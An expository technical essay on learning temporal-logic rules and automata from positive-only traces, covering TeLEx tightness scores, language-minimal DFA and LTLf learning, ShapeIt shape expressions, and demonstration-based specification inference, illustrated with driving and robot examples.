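The peak's position depends mainly on the first term, which is largest where r + e^(−βr) is smallest. The derivative of that sum, 1 − βe^(−βr), is zero at r = ln β / β, which is 0.230 for β = 10. The second term, −e^(−r), shifts the peak slightly to the right, to about 0.239. The learned bound is therefore 0.23 or 0.24 above the data, at α ≈ 8.24.

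A higher β tightens the bound, with the slack falling from about 0.15 at β = 20 to about 0.05 at β = 100. A higher β also makes the peak taller and narrower, which Jha and colleagues warn reduces numerical stability. The slack is useful because a solver that stops a little short of the peak still returns a rule that the recorded car satisfies.

### From thresholds to whole formulas

TeLEx combines the scores of a formula's parts with the same minimums and maximums as robustness. The temporal operators then multiply the result by a factor that depends on d, the length of the window:

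- For "eventually", the factor is 2/(1 + e^(γ(d+1))), which shrinks as the window gets longer.
- For "always", the factor is 2/(1 + e^(−γ(d+1))), which grows as the window gets longer.

This is because "eventually" is a stronger claim over a short window, and "always" is a stronger claim over a long one. The user sets γ ≥ 0. At γ = 0, both factors equal 1, so the length of the window has no effect.

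TeLEx looks for the setting that maximizes the lowest score among a set of traces, which is a max-min objective. If that lowest score is positive, all the traces satisfy the formula. TeLEx searches with a quasi-Newton solver, which finds the direction of each step by multiplying the slope of the score by the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives. This matrix describes how the slope is changing.

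The method's first theorem is that a trace satisfies a formula exactly when its score is at least zero, which holds because P has the right sign and both window factors are positive. The second is that if the best setting has a non-negative score and the resulting formula has robustness η on its worst trace, then the setting is ε-tight for every ε greater than η. This guarantee is modest, since even the setting α = 1000, which has robustness 992 on the recorded turn, is ε-tight for every ε greater than 992. The second theorem is useful only if η is small, so a user has to check η after each run.

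Jha and colleagues also argue that, for a single trace, suitable values of β and γ make η as small as desired. The turning example is a counterexample to that claim.

### "Eventually" has several peaks

The table above is no longer enough from α = 10, because the car's third sample then satisfies the condition too. At α = 10.24, the last sample has a margin of 2.24 and a low score, but the third sample, with speed 10, has a margin of 0.24 and the peak score of 2.24. "Eventually" takes the largest score in the window, so the formula scores 2.24, as it does at α = 8.24, 12.24 and 14.24. The loosest of these four rules accepts a car that holds a steady 14 through the bend, yet it gets the same score as the tightest.

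Raising β narrows the four peaks but doesn't remove any of them. The proof sketch for the claim about η covers windows with a blank bound, bare thresholds, and the connectives "and" and "or". It doesn't cover a fixed window around a blank threshold, such as F[0,6](speed ≤ α).

More data can make the problem worse. If we add a second acceptable turn with speeds 14, 12, 10 and 9, the tightest threshold for the pair is 9. The best score near that threshold is about 0.60, at α ≈ 9.05, because the car that reached 8 satisfies the condition by more than one unit. At α = 10.24, each car has a sample at exactly 10, so both get the peak score of 2.24. Maximising the objective therefore gives a loose threshold instead of the tight one. If a sensor samples a smoothly braking car often enough to record every speed between 14 and 8, every α from 8.24 to 14.24 gets essentially the same score.

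The solver's result then depends on where it starts. From α = 5, it increases α to 8.24. From α = 20, it decreases α to 14.24, where it stops at the first peak it reaches.

The problem comes from applying P to each sample before taking the maximum. Applying it once, to the robustness of the complete formula, gives a single peak at 8.24, which matches the shape that Jha and colleagues sketch for this example. But in templates with several blanks, this change would reward a formula with one tight bound, however loose the others are, because the robustness of an "and" is the smaller of its two parts' robustness values.

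Templates that contain "or" have a related problem that can be worse. One example is the template "within six seconds, speed drops to α or below, or the gap to the car ahead reaches at least d". Setting α to 8.24 gives the highest possible score, whatever d is. If d = −1000, every gap qualifies, so the rule accepts every trace and still gets the same top score.

### "Always" behaves better, with exceptions

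For G[0,6](speed ≤ α), the tightest threshold is 14. Suppose the window includes all four samples and the threshold is 14 + s. The margin is then s at the fastest sample and 6 + s at the slowest, and "always" takes the lower of the two scores, P(s) and P(6 + s). As s rises from zero, P(s) rises from 0 while P(6 + s) falls slowly from about 0.16, so the lower score is highest where they cross, at s ≈ 0.016. The learned bound is therefore about 14.016, and its margin is much smaller than the 0.23 at which P peaks. Although P is smooth, the complete score has a corner at the crossing point, because minimum and maximum operations can switch abruptly from one curve to another.

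For "speed always between a and b", the score is better than the definition of ε-tightness. Setting a to −1000 would lower the score to about 0.001, so the solver must tighten both bounds to score well. This works because both bounds apply to the same spread of speeds. But when different parts of a formula cover signals with different spreads, the part with the widest spread caps the score for the other parts.

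The paper's first experiment has this feature. Jha and colleagues took the signal x(t) = t sin(t²), which oscillates faster and more widely as time passes, and asked for an upper and a lower bound in each one-second interval. In the twelfth second the signal spans a range of nearly 24, so no setting can score above about 0.042 there, ignoring the window factor, which is the same for every interval. In the first second the signal never exceeds 0.84, yet an upper bound of 20 would score 0.05. Such a bound would not lower the total, because "and" takes the minimum of the scores.

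### The experiments

TeLEx nonetheless did well on that signal. Jha and colleagues used twelve templates, which covered one to twelve seconds and so had 2 to 24 blanks. They ran each template ten times because the solver's results vary. A plot of the bounds for the largest template shows them close to the signal throughout, with little variation between runs. Robustness was between 0.02 and 0.12, but this shows only that the tightest of the 24 bounds was tight, so the plot is better evidence. The solver evidently found good settings, even though bad ones can also score well.

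The slope-based solver was 30 to 100 times faster than differential evolution, a search method that does not use slopes. Differential evolution also found tight bounds when it finished, with robustness between 0.06 and 0.35, but it did not finish within an hour on templates with more than 18 blanks. This shows that the slope-based solver can handle many blanks, but not that the task needed a solver, since each bound is the highest or lowest value of the signal in the one second it covers.

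In another experiment, two simulated agents guarded a 10-by-10 grid where up to two intruders at a time could appear at eight marked places. Each agent moved towards the intruder closest to it. From 1,000 time steps, TeLEx learned that the agents dealt with every intruder within 39.001 steps and stayed at least 4.998 apart. The agents had no instruction to avoid each other, and their separation emerged from the policy of going to the closest intruder. Both numbers come from a single run. A longer run could contain a longer wait or a closer approach, which would break one of these rules even if nothing had gone wrong.

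The real data came from Udacity, an online education company that had published recordings for a self-driving challenge. Jha and colleagues used a 221-second drive along El Camino Real in California, with more than 13,000 samples of steering angle, torque, speed and other quantities. They wrote five templates, each with one blank:

| When this holds | Learned requirement | Seconds to learn |
|---|---|---|
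| steering angle beyond ±0.2 | speed ≤ 22.01 | 8.64 |
| torque beyond ±1.6 | speed ≤ 23.64 | 10.12 |
| angle ≥ 0.06 | torque ≥ −1.06 | 7.30 |
| angle ≤ −0.06 | torque ≤ 1.25 | 5.00 |
| torque ≤ 0 | angle ≤ 0.01 at some point soon after | 46.59 |

Robustness was at most 0.005 in every case, so each bound is very close to the data. The speed limit of 22.01 is, to within rounding, the highest speed this driver reached with the wheel turned past 0.2 during less than four minutes of driving. Sorting the samples by steering angle and taking the highest speed among those past 0.2 would give the same number.

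The fifth template is the only one with "eventually", and it barely tests the problem of multiple peaks because the "eventually" window is too short for the steering angle to change much. That window has length 1.2 × 10⁸, and the window for the whole drive has length 2.2 × 10¹¹, so the units must be nanoseconds and the shorter window lasts 0.12 seconds.

Jha and colleagues suggest several uses for such rules, including judging whether a driver is too cautious or too risky and enforcing the rules on autonomous cars. Comparing drivers seems reasonable, since a tight bound fairly summarises what a driver did. Enforcement needs more justification, since it would limit an autonomous car to the fastest turn one driver made on one road.

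An outside test of TeLEx was less favourable. Grover, Gupta and Křetínský (2026), in *Logic of Fuzzy Paths*, ran it on 20 paths of a robot going round an obstacle in a corridor, ten on each side, with 24 time steps per path. A template that bounded only the x coordinate gave −0.35 < x < 3.16, and one that bounded both coordinates added −1.35 < y < 1.27. All 20 paths satisfied both formulas, and the bounds looked tight.

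Their third template had two boxes, one for the early part of the path and one for the late part, with blanks for when the early box ends and the late one begins. TeLEx returned a formula requiring x below 1.69 from step 0 to step 18 and x above 2.16 from step 15 to step 25. These requirements contradict each other between steps 15 and 18, so neither the 20 paths nor any other path can satisfy the formula. The template allowed the early box to end at step 12 and the late one to start at step 20, which would have worked with the same bounds on x. TeLEx instead chose the longest window permitted for each box. The factor for "always" favours longer windows when scores are positive.

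This failure doesn't contradict the theorem about tightness, which applies only to a best setting with a non-negative score. By the other theorem, a formula has a negative score on any trace that violates it, so either the solver didn't reach the optimum or the software differs from the published definition. Checking the learned formula against the training traces takes almost no time and would have caught the error.

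### Units, β and γ

The slack of 0.24 is in whatever units the signal uses. If the turning car's speeds are in metres per second, the learned bound is 8.24 m/s. Converting the same recording to kilometres per hour turns 8 into 28.8 and gives a bound of 29.04 km/h, or 8.07 m/s, so the change of units makes the rule tighter. An engineer can correct for this by adjusting β when there is only one signal, but a formula with several signals still has only one β.

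Grover and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a formula that requires a robot to stay at least 2,000 millimetres from a wall and the temperature to stay at or above 18 degrees. Being 20 millimetres too close to the wall gives a robustness of −20, and so does being 20 degrees too cold. Rescaling the signals fixes this, but somebody has to know how many millimetres matter as much as one degree. TeLEx has the same problem because its scores start from the same margins.

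γ also has to suit the units of time. Jha and colleagues plot the window factors for γ between 0.01 and 0.02, with windows up to 500 long. The fifth driving template has an "eventually" window 120 million nanoseconds long, and with γ = 0.01 its factor is so small that a computer rounds it to zero. A usable γ would have to be about a hundred-millionth or less.

Jha and colleagues present γ as a way to trade tight time bounds against tight thresholds. In F[0,T](speed ≤ α), with both T and α blank, it in effect only determines whether shorter windows score higher. Three of the incomparable tight rules for the recorded turn are "at most 12 within two seconds", "at most 10 within four" and "at most 8 within six". With the usual slack on the threshold, P is 2.24 for all three, so their scores differ only in the window factor. At γ = 0.1 the total scores are 1.90, 1.69 and 1.48. Any other positive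 γ gives the same order, and γ = 0 gives a tie. If T can be nearly zero, the winning rule amounts to "at most 14.24 immediately", which limits how fast a car may enter a bend but doesn't require it to slow down.

### Choosing among incomparable tight rules

No adjustment of the score can remove this choice, because none of these rules implies another. One way to make the choice explicit is to rank the blanks by importance, tighten the most important one as far as it will go, and then tighten the next. Bartocci and colleagues describe this method, which other researchers use to group similar signals. For the recorded turn, tightening the threshold first gives "at most 8 within six seconds", while tightening the deadline first gives "at most 14 immediately". Jha and colleagues list the ability to state such preferences as future work.

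A ranking is at least easy to understand and dispute. If an engineer knows that drivers have six seconds to slow down, writing the six into the template is better still, because it leaves one blank with one tightest answer. The numbers β and γ affect the outcome just as much, but few people could predict from γ = 0.1 which deadline they would get.

### Where the template comes from

The template limits what a rule can exclude, however well the numbers fit. In the test by Grover and colleagues, the robot paths went round the obstacle on both sides. Any single box that includes all the paths also contains the obstacle, so the formula accepts a robot that drives straight into the obstacle, and better optimization can't prevent this.

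Small mistakes in writing a template also matter. In Jha and colleagues' driving example, the printed formula requires the car to slow down if the steering angle is at least 0.2, and they evaluate it at the start of the recording, when the angle is 0.1. The condition therefore doesn't apply, and the formula is true for every α. The calculation works only from the next sample, where the turn begins. Putting "always" in front of the formula, as the Udacity templates do, makes it apply to every turn.

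A person no longer has to write every template by hand. *Video2STL* (2026) uses a vision-language model to generate temporal specifications for robot learning, and describes fitting parameters to expert demonstrators' movements. A generated template can still have the wrong structure, and fitting its numbers tightly to acceptable behaviour won't reveal the mistake.

An extension of TeLEx from 2019 learns the structure as well. Bartocci and colleagues describe the procedure. A person still supplies the basic threshold conditions, such as "speed ≤ blank", and the learner builds formulas from them in rounds:

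1. Start with short formulas that apply "always", "eventually" or "until" to the basic conditions, with blank time windows.
2. Fill in the blanks of each formula with the tightness score.
3. Discard formulas according to their robustness on the recorded traces.
4. Stop if one formula is left and return it, or report failure if none is left.
5. Otherwise, build larger formulas by wrapping the survivors in further temporal operators or joining them with "or", and go back to step 2.

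In early rounds the learner keeps a varied set of formulas, including some that the traces violate. Later it favours formulas that fit all the traces tightly. It needs the violated formulas to build useful rules with "or", because joining two formulas that every trace already satisfies only produces a weaker rule. For example, each path might violate one of "pass the obstacle on the left" and "pass it on the right" and satisfy the other. Joined by "or", the two formulas fit all the paths and exclude the collision that a single box allows.

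The stated goal is the tightest formula that all the traces satisfy, but the scores can't be compared fairly across formulas with different structures. For the recorded turn at γ = 0, the best "eventually" rule scores 2.24 and the best "always" rule about 0.16. The gap comes from how the two operators combine samples, not from how many other traces each rule would accept. Robustness has the same problem, because it is close to zero for any formula that touches the data at one point, however much the formula permits elsewhere. A fair comparison needs a measure of how much behaviour each rule allows. For rules about discrete events, a learner can compare the sets of accepted traces directly.

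## Choosing the smallest set of behaviours under a size limit

One rule about discrete events is tighter than another if it accepts only some of the traces that the other accepts. A search can therefore do without a template and look for any rule that fits the recordings, provided that no tighter rule also fits them. Without a further limit, this search always returns a rule that accepts only the recorded traces. Avellaneda and Petrenko (2018), in *Inferring DFA without Negative Examples*, therefore also cap the number of states.

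In their version of the task, the learner receives a set of positive traces and a number n. It must return a DFA that

- accepts every positive trace,
- has at most n states, and
- is *language-minimal*, meaning that no other DFA satisfying the first two conditions accepts a proper subset of its traces.

Roy and colleagues pose the same problem for LTLf. They measure a formula's size by counting its distinct subformulas, so G(turn → F slow) has size five: turn, slow, F slow, turn → F slow, and the whole formula.

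### Two traces, five different rules

Suppose a car logs only two events, turning (a) and slowing down (b), and the two recordings are ab and abab. A DFA has a transition for every symbol in every state, so one that permanently rejects a trace after some mistake needs a state for rejected traces.

| State limit n | A language-minimal rule | Examples it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | any trace | empty trace, a, b |
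| 2 | the trace ends in an odd run of b | b, ab, abbb |
| 3 | ab repeated any number of times, including none | empty trace, ab, ababab |
| 4 or 5 | ab repeated at least once | ab, abab, ababab |
| 6 or more | only the two recorded traces | ab, abab |

The data are the same in every row, so the differences in generalization come from the size limit. To accept abab and reject every unrecorded trace, a machine needs six states: one for each stage of abab (nothing yet, a, ab, aba, abab) and one for rejection. With five or fewer, it has to reuse a state, which makes it accept traces that nobody recorded. Avellaneda and Petrenko describe the maximum number of states as setting the degree of approximation. We can't tell from the two recordings which row is right.

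### Several minimal rules, some of them odd

Roy and colleagues note that a task can have several language-minimal answers, as happens here for n = 2. With two states and two symbols there are only 16 ways to wire a machine. For each wiring, the tightest choice is to accept only in the states where the recorded traces end, so a person can check all the cases by hand. Four minimal rules remain:

| Minimal rule for n = 2 | Accepted traces of up to two symbols |
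|---|---|
| ends in an odd run of b | b, ab |
| has an odd run of b after the last a, or has no a and an even number of b | empty trace, ab, bb |
| contains at least one a | a, aa, ab, ba |
| has an even number of symbols | empty trace, aa, ab, ba, bb |

The third rule accepts a car that turns repeatedly without ever slowing down. The rule is still minimal, because no two-state machine that fits the data accepts a proper subset of its traces. A learner can't combine it with one of the others, because requiring both an a and an even number of symbols takes four states, which exceeds the limit of two.

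An engineer would probably want the rule "every turn is eventually followed by slowing". With only these two events, that rule accepts every trace that doesn't end in a. It fits both recordings and needs only two states, but the odd-run rule is strictly tighter, so a language-minimal learner never returns the engineer's rule. The odd-run rule rejects a trace in which a car turns and then slows down in two steps.

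A limit of three states still allows more than one minimal rule. One is (ab)*, meaning any number of repetitions of ab. Another is "ends in b and never has two b's in a row", which accepts b and aab but rejects the empty trace, while (ab)* accepts the empty trace and rejects the other two.

More recordings can remove the ambiguity. If the log also contains an empty trace (a drive with neither event) and the single event b, the only minimal two-state rule left is "every turn is followed by slowing". If the true rule fits within n states, a complete text eventually identifies it, as with any finite class, by eliminating every machine that rejects an acceptable behaviour. The true rule is then the only minimal one left. If the true rule needs more than n states, the learner is eventually left with machines that accept every acceptable behaviour and at least one forbidden one.

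### Searching for a tighter machine

Avellaneda and Petrenko's algorithm turns the task into a series of ordinary learning problems with positive and negative traces. The negative set starts empty. Whenever a comparison shows that a candidate is not minimal, the algorithm adds a negative trace to exclude that candidate and searches again. These traces count as negative only because a tighter machine that fits the recordings rejects them, not because anyone has judged them unacceptable.

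Roy and colleagues found that this method spends many rounds on machines that are no tighter than the best one so far. Their *symbolic* algorithm instead starts with the one-state machine that accepts everything and, in each round, uses a SAT solver to look for a strictly tighter machine that fits the data. A SAT solver is a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. If the solver finds such values, they describe the next machine. If it proves that none exist, the current machine is language-minimal and the search stops.

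The formula given to the solver has four parts:

1. The new machine is a proper DFA. One variable for each possible transition records whether the machine has it, and one for each state records whether the state accepts.
2. The new machine accepts all the recordings. The formula follows every recorded trace through the machine and requires the state at its end to accept.
3. The new machine accepts nothing that the current one rejects. The formula tracks which pairs of states, one from each machine, a single trace can reach. Wherever the current machine's state rejects, the new machine's state must reject too.
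4. The two machines are not equivalent. The variables spell out one trace that the current machine accepts and the new one rejects.

The fourth part needs a limit on the length of that trace, and Roy and colleagues use n². When both machines read the same trace, they pass through at most n² different pairs of states. A shortest distinguishing trace never repeats a pair, because cutting out the loop would give a shorter one.

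*Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (Bordais and Neider, 2025) uses a sharper limit of 2n − 2 and proves that it cannot be lowered. The two-state rules "ends in b" and "ends in an odd run of b" reach this limit, since they agree on every trace shorter than two symbols and differ on bb. For n = 10, the limit falls from 100 to 18. The fourth part has a variable for each position and pair of states, so this would cut the number of variables from about 10,000 to about 1,900.

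The symbolic algorithm returns one minimal machine, and the solver's choices can affect which one. With n = 3 and the recordings ab and abab, the solver may return the odd-run rule first. Every later machine must then reject the empty trace, so the search can't return (ab)* and can end at "ends in b and never has two b's in a row". Roy and colleagues leave finding all the minimal machines to future work.

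### Counting accepted traces

Bordais and Neider compare machines by counting accepted traces instead of comparing sets of traces. Among the machines with at most n states that fit the data, they look for one that accepts the fewest traces of length up to 2n − 2. Any such machine is language-minimal. If another of these machines accepted only a strict subset of its traces, the two would differ on some trace within that length, so the other machine would have the lower count.

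In the running example, this criterion selects the odd-run rule for n = 2, which accepts two traces, while the other candidates accept three, four and five. For n = 3 it selects (ab)*, which accepts only three traces of up to four symbols. The choice depends partly on the maximum trace length counted. If the count for n = 2 included traces of three symbols, the first two rules in the table would tie at five.

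Deciding whether some machine stays within a given count of traces is NP-complete, so a method that is fast in every case is unlikely. Binary search can still find the lowest count. With eight states and three symbols, there are 7,174,453 traces of up to 14 symbols, so 23 yes-or-no questions are enough. The best known bound on the number of rounds in the symbolic algorithm grows exponentially with n.

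Bordais and Neider wrote the counting task as an integer linear program, in which a solver minimizes a sum subject to linear constraints, and compared it with the older symbolic algorithm on the 28 samples from Roy and colleagues. The symbolic algorithm was much faster in practice, and they report that it needed only about 20 rounds at worst. Counting was more useful for choosing a starting point. They ran a random search for a machine with a low count and passed that machine to the symbolic algorithm. This was clearly faster overall on three of the ten samples where the symbolic algorithm alone took at least 500 seconds. Nine of those ten runs had a limit of only eight states, and the tenth had a limit of seven.

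### Temporal formulas and the shortcut K = 8

Searching over LTLf formulas instead of DFAs changes which generalizations are possible. Three of the four minimal two-state DFAs depend on whether a count is odd or even, which no LTLf formula can express. An LTLf formula of size one, *a*, is enough to fit both recordings, and it accepts any trace that begins with a turn.

The search also becomes harder. The smallest DFA equivalent to an LTLf formula of size n can have doubly exponentially many states in n. Roy and colleagues apply their squared bound to DFAs of that size, which limits the length of a distinguishing trace to K = 2^(2^(n+1)), or 65,536 for n = 3 and about 3 × 10⁶¹⁶ for n = 10.

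Their *semi-symbolic* algorithm avoids part of the problem by leaving the inclusion test out of the SAT formula. The solver only has to find a formula that fits the data and rejects at least one trace that the current formula accepts. A separate step converts both formulas to automata and checks whether the new one is tighter. If so, the new formula replaces the current one. If not, the algorithm adds a negative trace to stop the solver from proposing the same formula again. This trace must satisfy the new formula and violate the current one. The printed pseudocode swaps the two formulas, but the prose description of a second, purely counterexample-guided algorithm has them right.

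The semi-symbolic algorithm still has to write out a distinguishing trace of up to K symbols. In the experiments, Roy and colleagues set K = 8 and acknowledge that the algorithm then no longer solves the stated problem. For example, the formula "the ninth event is not a" has size ten, within their limit of n = 10. It is true of every trace with eight events or fewer, because such traces have no ninth event, so the solver cannot recognise it as tighter than "true". The recorded traces in their test on known formulas were longer than K, with ten events each.

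The survey by Neider and Roy lists this work as guaranteeing language-minimal formulas. The counterexample-guided algorithm does guarantee them if it runs to completion, but the faster one with K = 8 does not.

### What the experiments measured

For DFAs, Roy and colleagues generated 28 random machines with 2 to 10 states and drew 1,000 accepted traces from each, with lengths from 1 to 10. On average, the symbolic algorithm needed 0.14 times as many rounds as Avellaneda and Petrenko's algorithm and 1.09 times as much running time. Each of its rounds takes longer because the SAT formula includes the comparison between machines. These results don't show how often either algorithm recovered the machine that produced the traces.

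The LTLf test compares the learned formulas with the true ones. Roy and colleagues took 12 common patterns, such as "a₀ never happens" and "once a₁ happens, a₀ always holds", and generated 10,000 traces satisfying each. The size limit was 10 and the time limit was 1,000 seconds. The semi-symbolic algorithm ran 174% faster on average than the counterexample-guided one. It returned a formula at least as specific as the true one for 5 of the 12 patterns, while the counterexample-guided algorithm did so for 3.

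In the other seven cases, the faster algorithm's formula accepted at least one trace that the true formula forbids. There are several possible reasons. A search that runs out of time may leave a formula that fits the data but is too loose. The shortcut K = 8 can end a search too early. Even a finished search can return a minimal formula whose set of accepted traces only partly overlaps with that of the true formula. Two of the 12 true formulas, as written, also have 17 and 19 distinct subformulas, well over the limit of 10. The five successes may not be exact matches, since a formula that is more specific than the true one rejects some acceptable traces.

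The last test had no known answer. Roy and colleagues took 10,000 traces of a simulated drone, described by yes-or-no features such as "low battery" and "gliding", and split them into three groups with a clustering algorithm. Two of the learned formulas were:

- (F glide) → (G glide): the drone either glides for the whole flight or never glides.
- G(yaw change → roll change): whenever the drone changes its heading, it also changes its sideways tilt.

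Gaglione, Roy and colleagues (2022) add in *Learning Temporal Logic Properties* that the three groups were not separable, so the formulas described the whole dataset rather than three distinct strategies. The gliding formula, of size four, took 36 seconds to learn. The drone's control policies came from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Both formulas are easy to read, but they are not equally suitable as requirements. Many aircraft tilt to turn, whereas never switching between powered flight and gliding could just be peculiar to these policies. A monitor that enforced it would raise an alarm when a drone cut its engine to glide in to land.

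### A fragment that can have one tightest rule

*Learning Properties in LTL ∩ ACTL from Positive Examples Only* (Ehlers, Gavran and Neider, 2020) uses a smaller concept class, the properties that both linear temporal logic (LTL) and ACTL can express. ACTL is a logic about branching futures, and each of its temporal claims must hold on all of those futures. *Universal very-weak automata*, which read infinite traces, express exactly the properties in this class.

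"Universal" means that the automaton can follow several transitions at once and accepts a trace only if every resulting run is acceptable. "Very weak" means that every loop goes from a state back to itself, so a run that leaves a state never returns to it. For the turning rule, one run stays in a "watching" state forever. Each turn starts another run in a "slowing owed" state, and that run ends when the car slows down. The automaton rejects the trace if any run stays in "slowing owed" forever.

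In this form, two automata can be combined with "and" by placing them side by side, because all the runs of both must be acceptable. A learner can therefore limit the length of each path through the automaton without limiting the number of paths. The resulting class is closed under intersection, so it has a single tightest fit, which is the conjunction of all the short-path rules that the recordings satisfy. Limiting the total number of DFA states doesn't produce a class closed under intersection, which is why the two-state example had four minimal answers. However, the conjunction may contain many paths, even if a person can read each one separately.

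Roy and colleagues point out that these automata are strictly less expressive than linear temporal logic, so the method does not extend to the whole logic. For example, the fragment excludes F G safe, which requires the system to reach a point after which it stays safe forever.

### Shapes as symbols

A measured signal has no ready-made symbols for an automaton to read. In *Mining Shape Expressions from Positive Examples*, Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues (2020) create them by cutting the signal into simple shapes. A *shape expression* is a regular expression (a pattern built from sequence, choice and repetition) whose symbols are shapes such as lines, exponential curves and sine waves. Each shape has parameters with permitted ranges, such as a line's slope, offset and duration. A stretch of signal matches a line if its mean squared distance from some permitted line is small enough, so the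 match tolerates noise.

Their tool for the version with straight lines, described in *Mining Shape Expressions with ShapeIt* (Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021), works in four steps:

1. Split each signal into as few line segments as possible while keeping the error of each segment below a threshold.
2. Group similar segments, give each group a letter, and record the smallest ranges of slope, offset and duration that cover the group.
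3. Learn a DFA from the resulting sequences of letters.
4. Convert the DFA into a regular expression.

The second step fits the numbers tightly, as TeLEx tries to do, but the structure comes from the data instead of a template. The error threshold has a similar effect to the state limit. Bartocci and colleagues tested the tool on 57 light-spectrum recordings of one kind of wine, each with 234 samples. With a threshold of 0.05, it found four kinds of segment and the sequence B·D·A·C·D·A·B, in which each D·A is a rise followed by a fall. This sequence captured the two main peaks but missed a small one just after the first. With a threshold of 0.5, the expression shrank to K·(L + M), one segment followed by either of two others. Learning from all 57 recordings took about 29 seconds, almost all of it spent on segmentation.

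It is less clear what controls generalization in the third step. ShapeIt uses RPNI (regular positive and negative inference), an algorithm that starts with a tree of the observed sequences and merges states as long as the machine still rejects every negative sequence. Without negative sequences, nothing blocks a merge, so the standard procedure would collapse the tree into a single state that accepts any sequence of the observed letters. The wine expression is a fixed sequence, so something must have stopped the merging, but the description of the tool doesn't include the reason or any guarantee of language minimality.

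The published examples show that people can interpret the expressions. In a second example, Bartocci and colleagues used the outlines of 26 fish of one species and matched the repeated rise and fall to the upper and lower edges of the body. They did not test how much the expressions exclude. A simple test would have been to count how many of the wine dataset's 54 recordings of another kind of wine match the learned expression.

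## Preferring rules that chance behaviour would rarely satisfy

Bordais and Neider's criterion counts accepted traces and weights them equally, although some traces are much more likely than others to occur by chance. Five recordings of a robot following a rule are weak evidence that anyone intended the rule if a robot moving at random would follow it half the time. They are much stronger evidence if a randomly moving robot would follow it only one time in twenty, because coincidence is then a poor explanation.

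*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2018) turns this comparison into a score. Its traces are *demonstrations*, produced by someone trying to follow a rule that the learner doesn't know. The learner also needs a model of the environment that lists the available actions and what each one leads to, and a log of a car's speed doesn't include this information.

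### From two rates to a score

For a candidate rule, let p be the rate at which the demonstrator satisfies it. Let q be the *random rate*, at which an agent that picks every action uniformly at random would satisfy it. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues then apply the principle of maximum entropy, which means choosing the probability distribution that matches the known facts and assumes as little as possible beyond them. The only fact here is p. The resulting distribution takes the random agent's probability for each trace and rescales it:

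- If the trace satisfies the rule, multiply by p/q.
- If the trace violates the rule, multiply by (1 − p)/(1 − q).

The satisfying traces had a total probability of q, so after rescaling they have a total of p, as required.

Suppose k of N independent demonstrations satisfy the rule. The random agent's probabilities for those traces are the same whichever rule is under test, so they cancel when the learner compares rules. What remains is

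score = (p/q)ᵏ × ((1 − p)/(1 − q))ᴺ⁻ᵏ

The learner estimates p as k/N. If every demonstration satisfies the rule, p is 1, the second factor equals 1, and the score is (1/q)ᴺ. With five demonstrations, a rule with a random rate of 50% scores 2⁵ = 32, and a rule with a random rate of 5% scores 20⁵ = 3.2 million.

The score also tolerates mistakes. If one of the five demonstrations breaks the 5% rule, p falls to 0.8 and the score to about 13,800, still far above 32. The methods in earlier sections would discard that rule.

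The formula needs a correction because it gives a rule and its opposite the same score. Suppose all five demonstrations avoid lava, as 5% of random runs do. The rule "avoid lava" scores 3.2 million, but so does "touch lava at some point", which has p = 0 and q = 0.95. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore rule out any candidate that the demonstrator satisfies less often than chance.

### The size principle

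The same preference appears in cognitive science. Tenenbaum's *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning* assumes that positive examples are drawn at random from the concept being learned. A concept of size |h| then gives n examples a probability density of 1/|h|ⁿ if it contains them all, and zero otherwise. The advantage of smaller concepts therefore grows exponentially with n, which Tenenbaum calls the *size principle*. If a random agent produces every trace equally often, q is the share of all traces that the rule accepts, and (1/q)ᴺ matches the size principle's likelihood up to a constant factor. Otherwise, q measures size with each trace weighted by how likely the random agent is to produce it.

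The principle depends on how the examples arise. If someone picks examples without regard to the concept and a teacher then labels them, every concept that agrees with the labels explains the choice of examples equally well, so a concept's size is irrelevant. The principle also fails for the driver who always brakes to 8 or below, because that driver's turns are not a random sample of the acceptable ones.

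Tenenbaum tested the idea on six people, who saw between 2 and 50 dots on a screen and guessed the rectangle of "healthy" insulin and cholesterol levels that the dots came from. Their rectangles extended beyond the dots, and further when the dots were few or widely spread. The maximum-likelihood answer, the smallest rectangle containing all the dots, would not extend beyond them.

Tenenbaum's model fits people's judgements better because it averages over all possible rectangles instead of picking one. For a single range, and a prior with no preferred scale, if n examples span a width r, a point at distance d outside them belongs to the concept with probability (r/(r + d))ⁿ⁻¹. Suppose four cars enter a bend at speeds between 8 and 14. Speeds between 14 and about 15.6 are then more likely than not to be acceptable. With fifty cars covering the same range, the upper limit falls to about 14.1.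 A learner that returns only the highest-scoring range stops at 14 in both cases.

### Searching without scoring every rule

Checking whether a demonstration satisfies a rule is quick, but computing the exact rate at which random behaviour would satisfy it can be very slow, because that amounts to counting all the traces that satisfy the rule. The search by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore tries to compute as few of these rates as possible.

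The argument relies on two facts. Letting a rule accept more traces can't lower its random rate, and among rules that the same number of demonstrations satisfy, the score never rises as the random rate rises. The second fact is the paper's Lemma 2, but the printed inequality is reversed. The paper's text and proof both have the score falling, as the rest of the argument requires. Together, the two facts imply Theorem 1, that among nested rules that fit the same demonstrations, the narrowest has the highest score.

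For example, a learner might use five cars whose lowest speeds are 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9 to choose the whole number α in the rule "the car gets down to α within six seconds". Every α from 9 upwards fits all five cars, so of those values only 9 needs scoring. The value 8 fits three cars and 7 fits one. If the random rates for 7, 8 and 9 are 10%, 15% and 25%, the scores are about 1.2, 14 and 1,024, and the learner picks 9 after computing three random rates.

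Most concept classes branch, so the candidates form a lattice, with "false" at the bottom, "true" at the top, and links from each rule to the slightly broader rules it implies. The algorithm works upwards from "false". At each rule, it counts the demonstrations that satisfy the rule. If a rule directly below has the same count, the algorithm skips the current one, because the narrower rule scores at least as well. Otherwise, it computes the random rate and keeps the rule if its score is the best so far.

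### Do not recharge while wet

The main experiment used a robot on a grid with red tiles for lava, yellow for recharging, blue for water and brown for drying. The robot's known task was to reach a recharge tile and avoid lava. Five demonstrations were meant to teach it a further rule, that a wet robot must dry off before it recharges. The concept class had 930 candidates, each combining the known task with a short formula about the four colours, using operators such as "always so far" and "since".

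The search took about 95 seconds and computed 172 random rates, for about 18% of the candidates. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues report an improvement of about 5.5 times over scoring every candidate. The search selected the intended rule: whenever the robot is on a recharge tile and has touched water, it has not touched water since it last visited a drying tile. The printed formula is slightly too complex for their grammar, but the grammar contains an equivalent: "if the robot has touched water and no drying tile since, it is not on a recharge tile".

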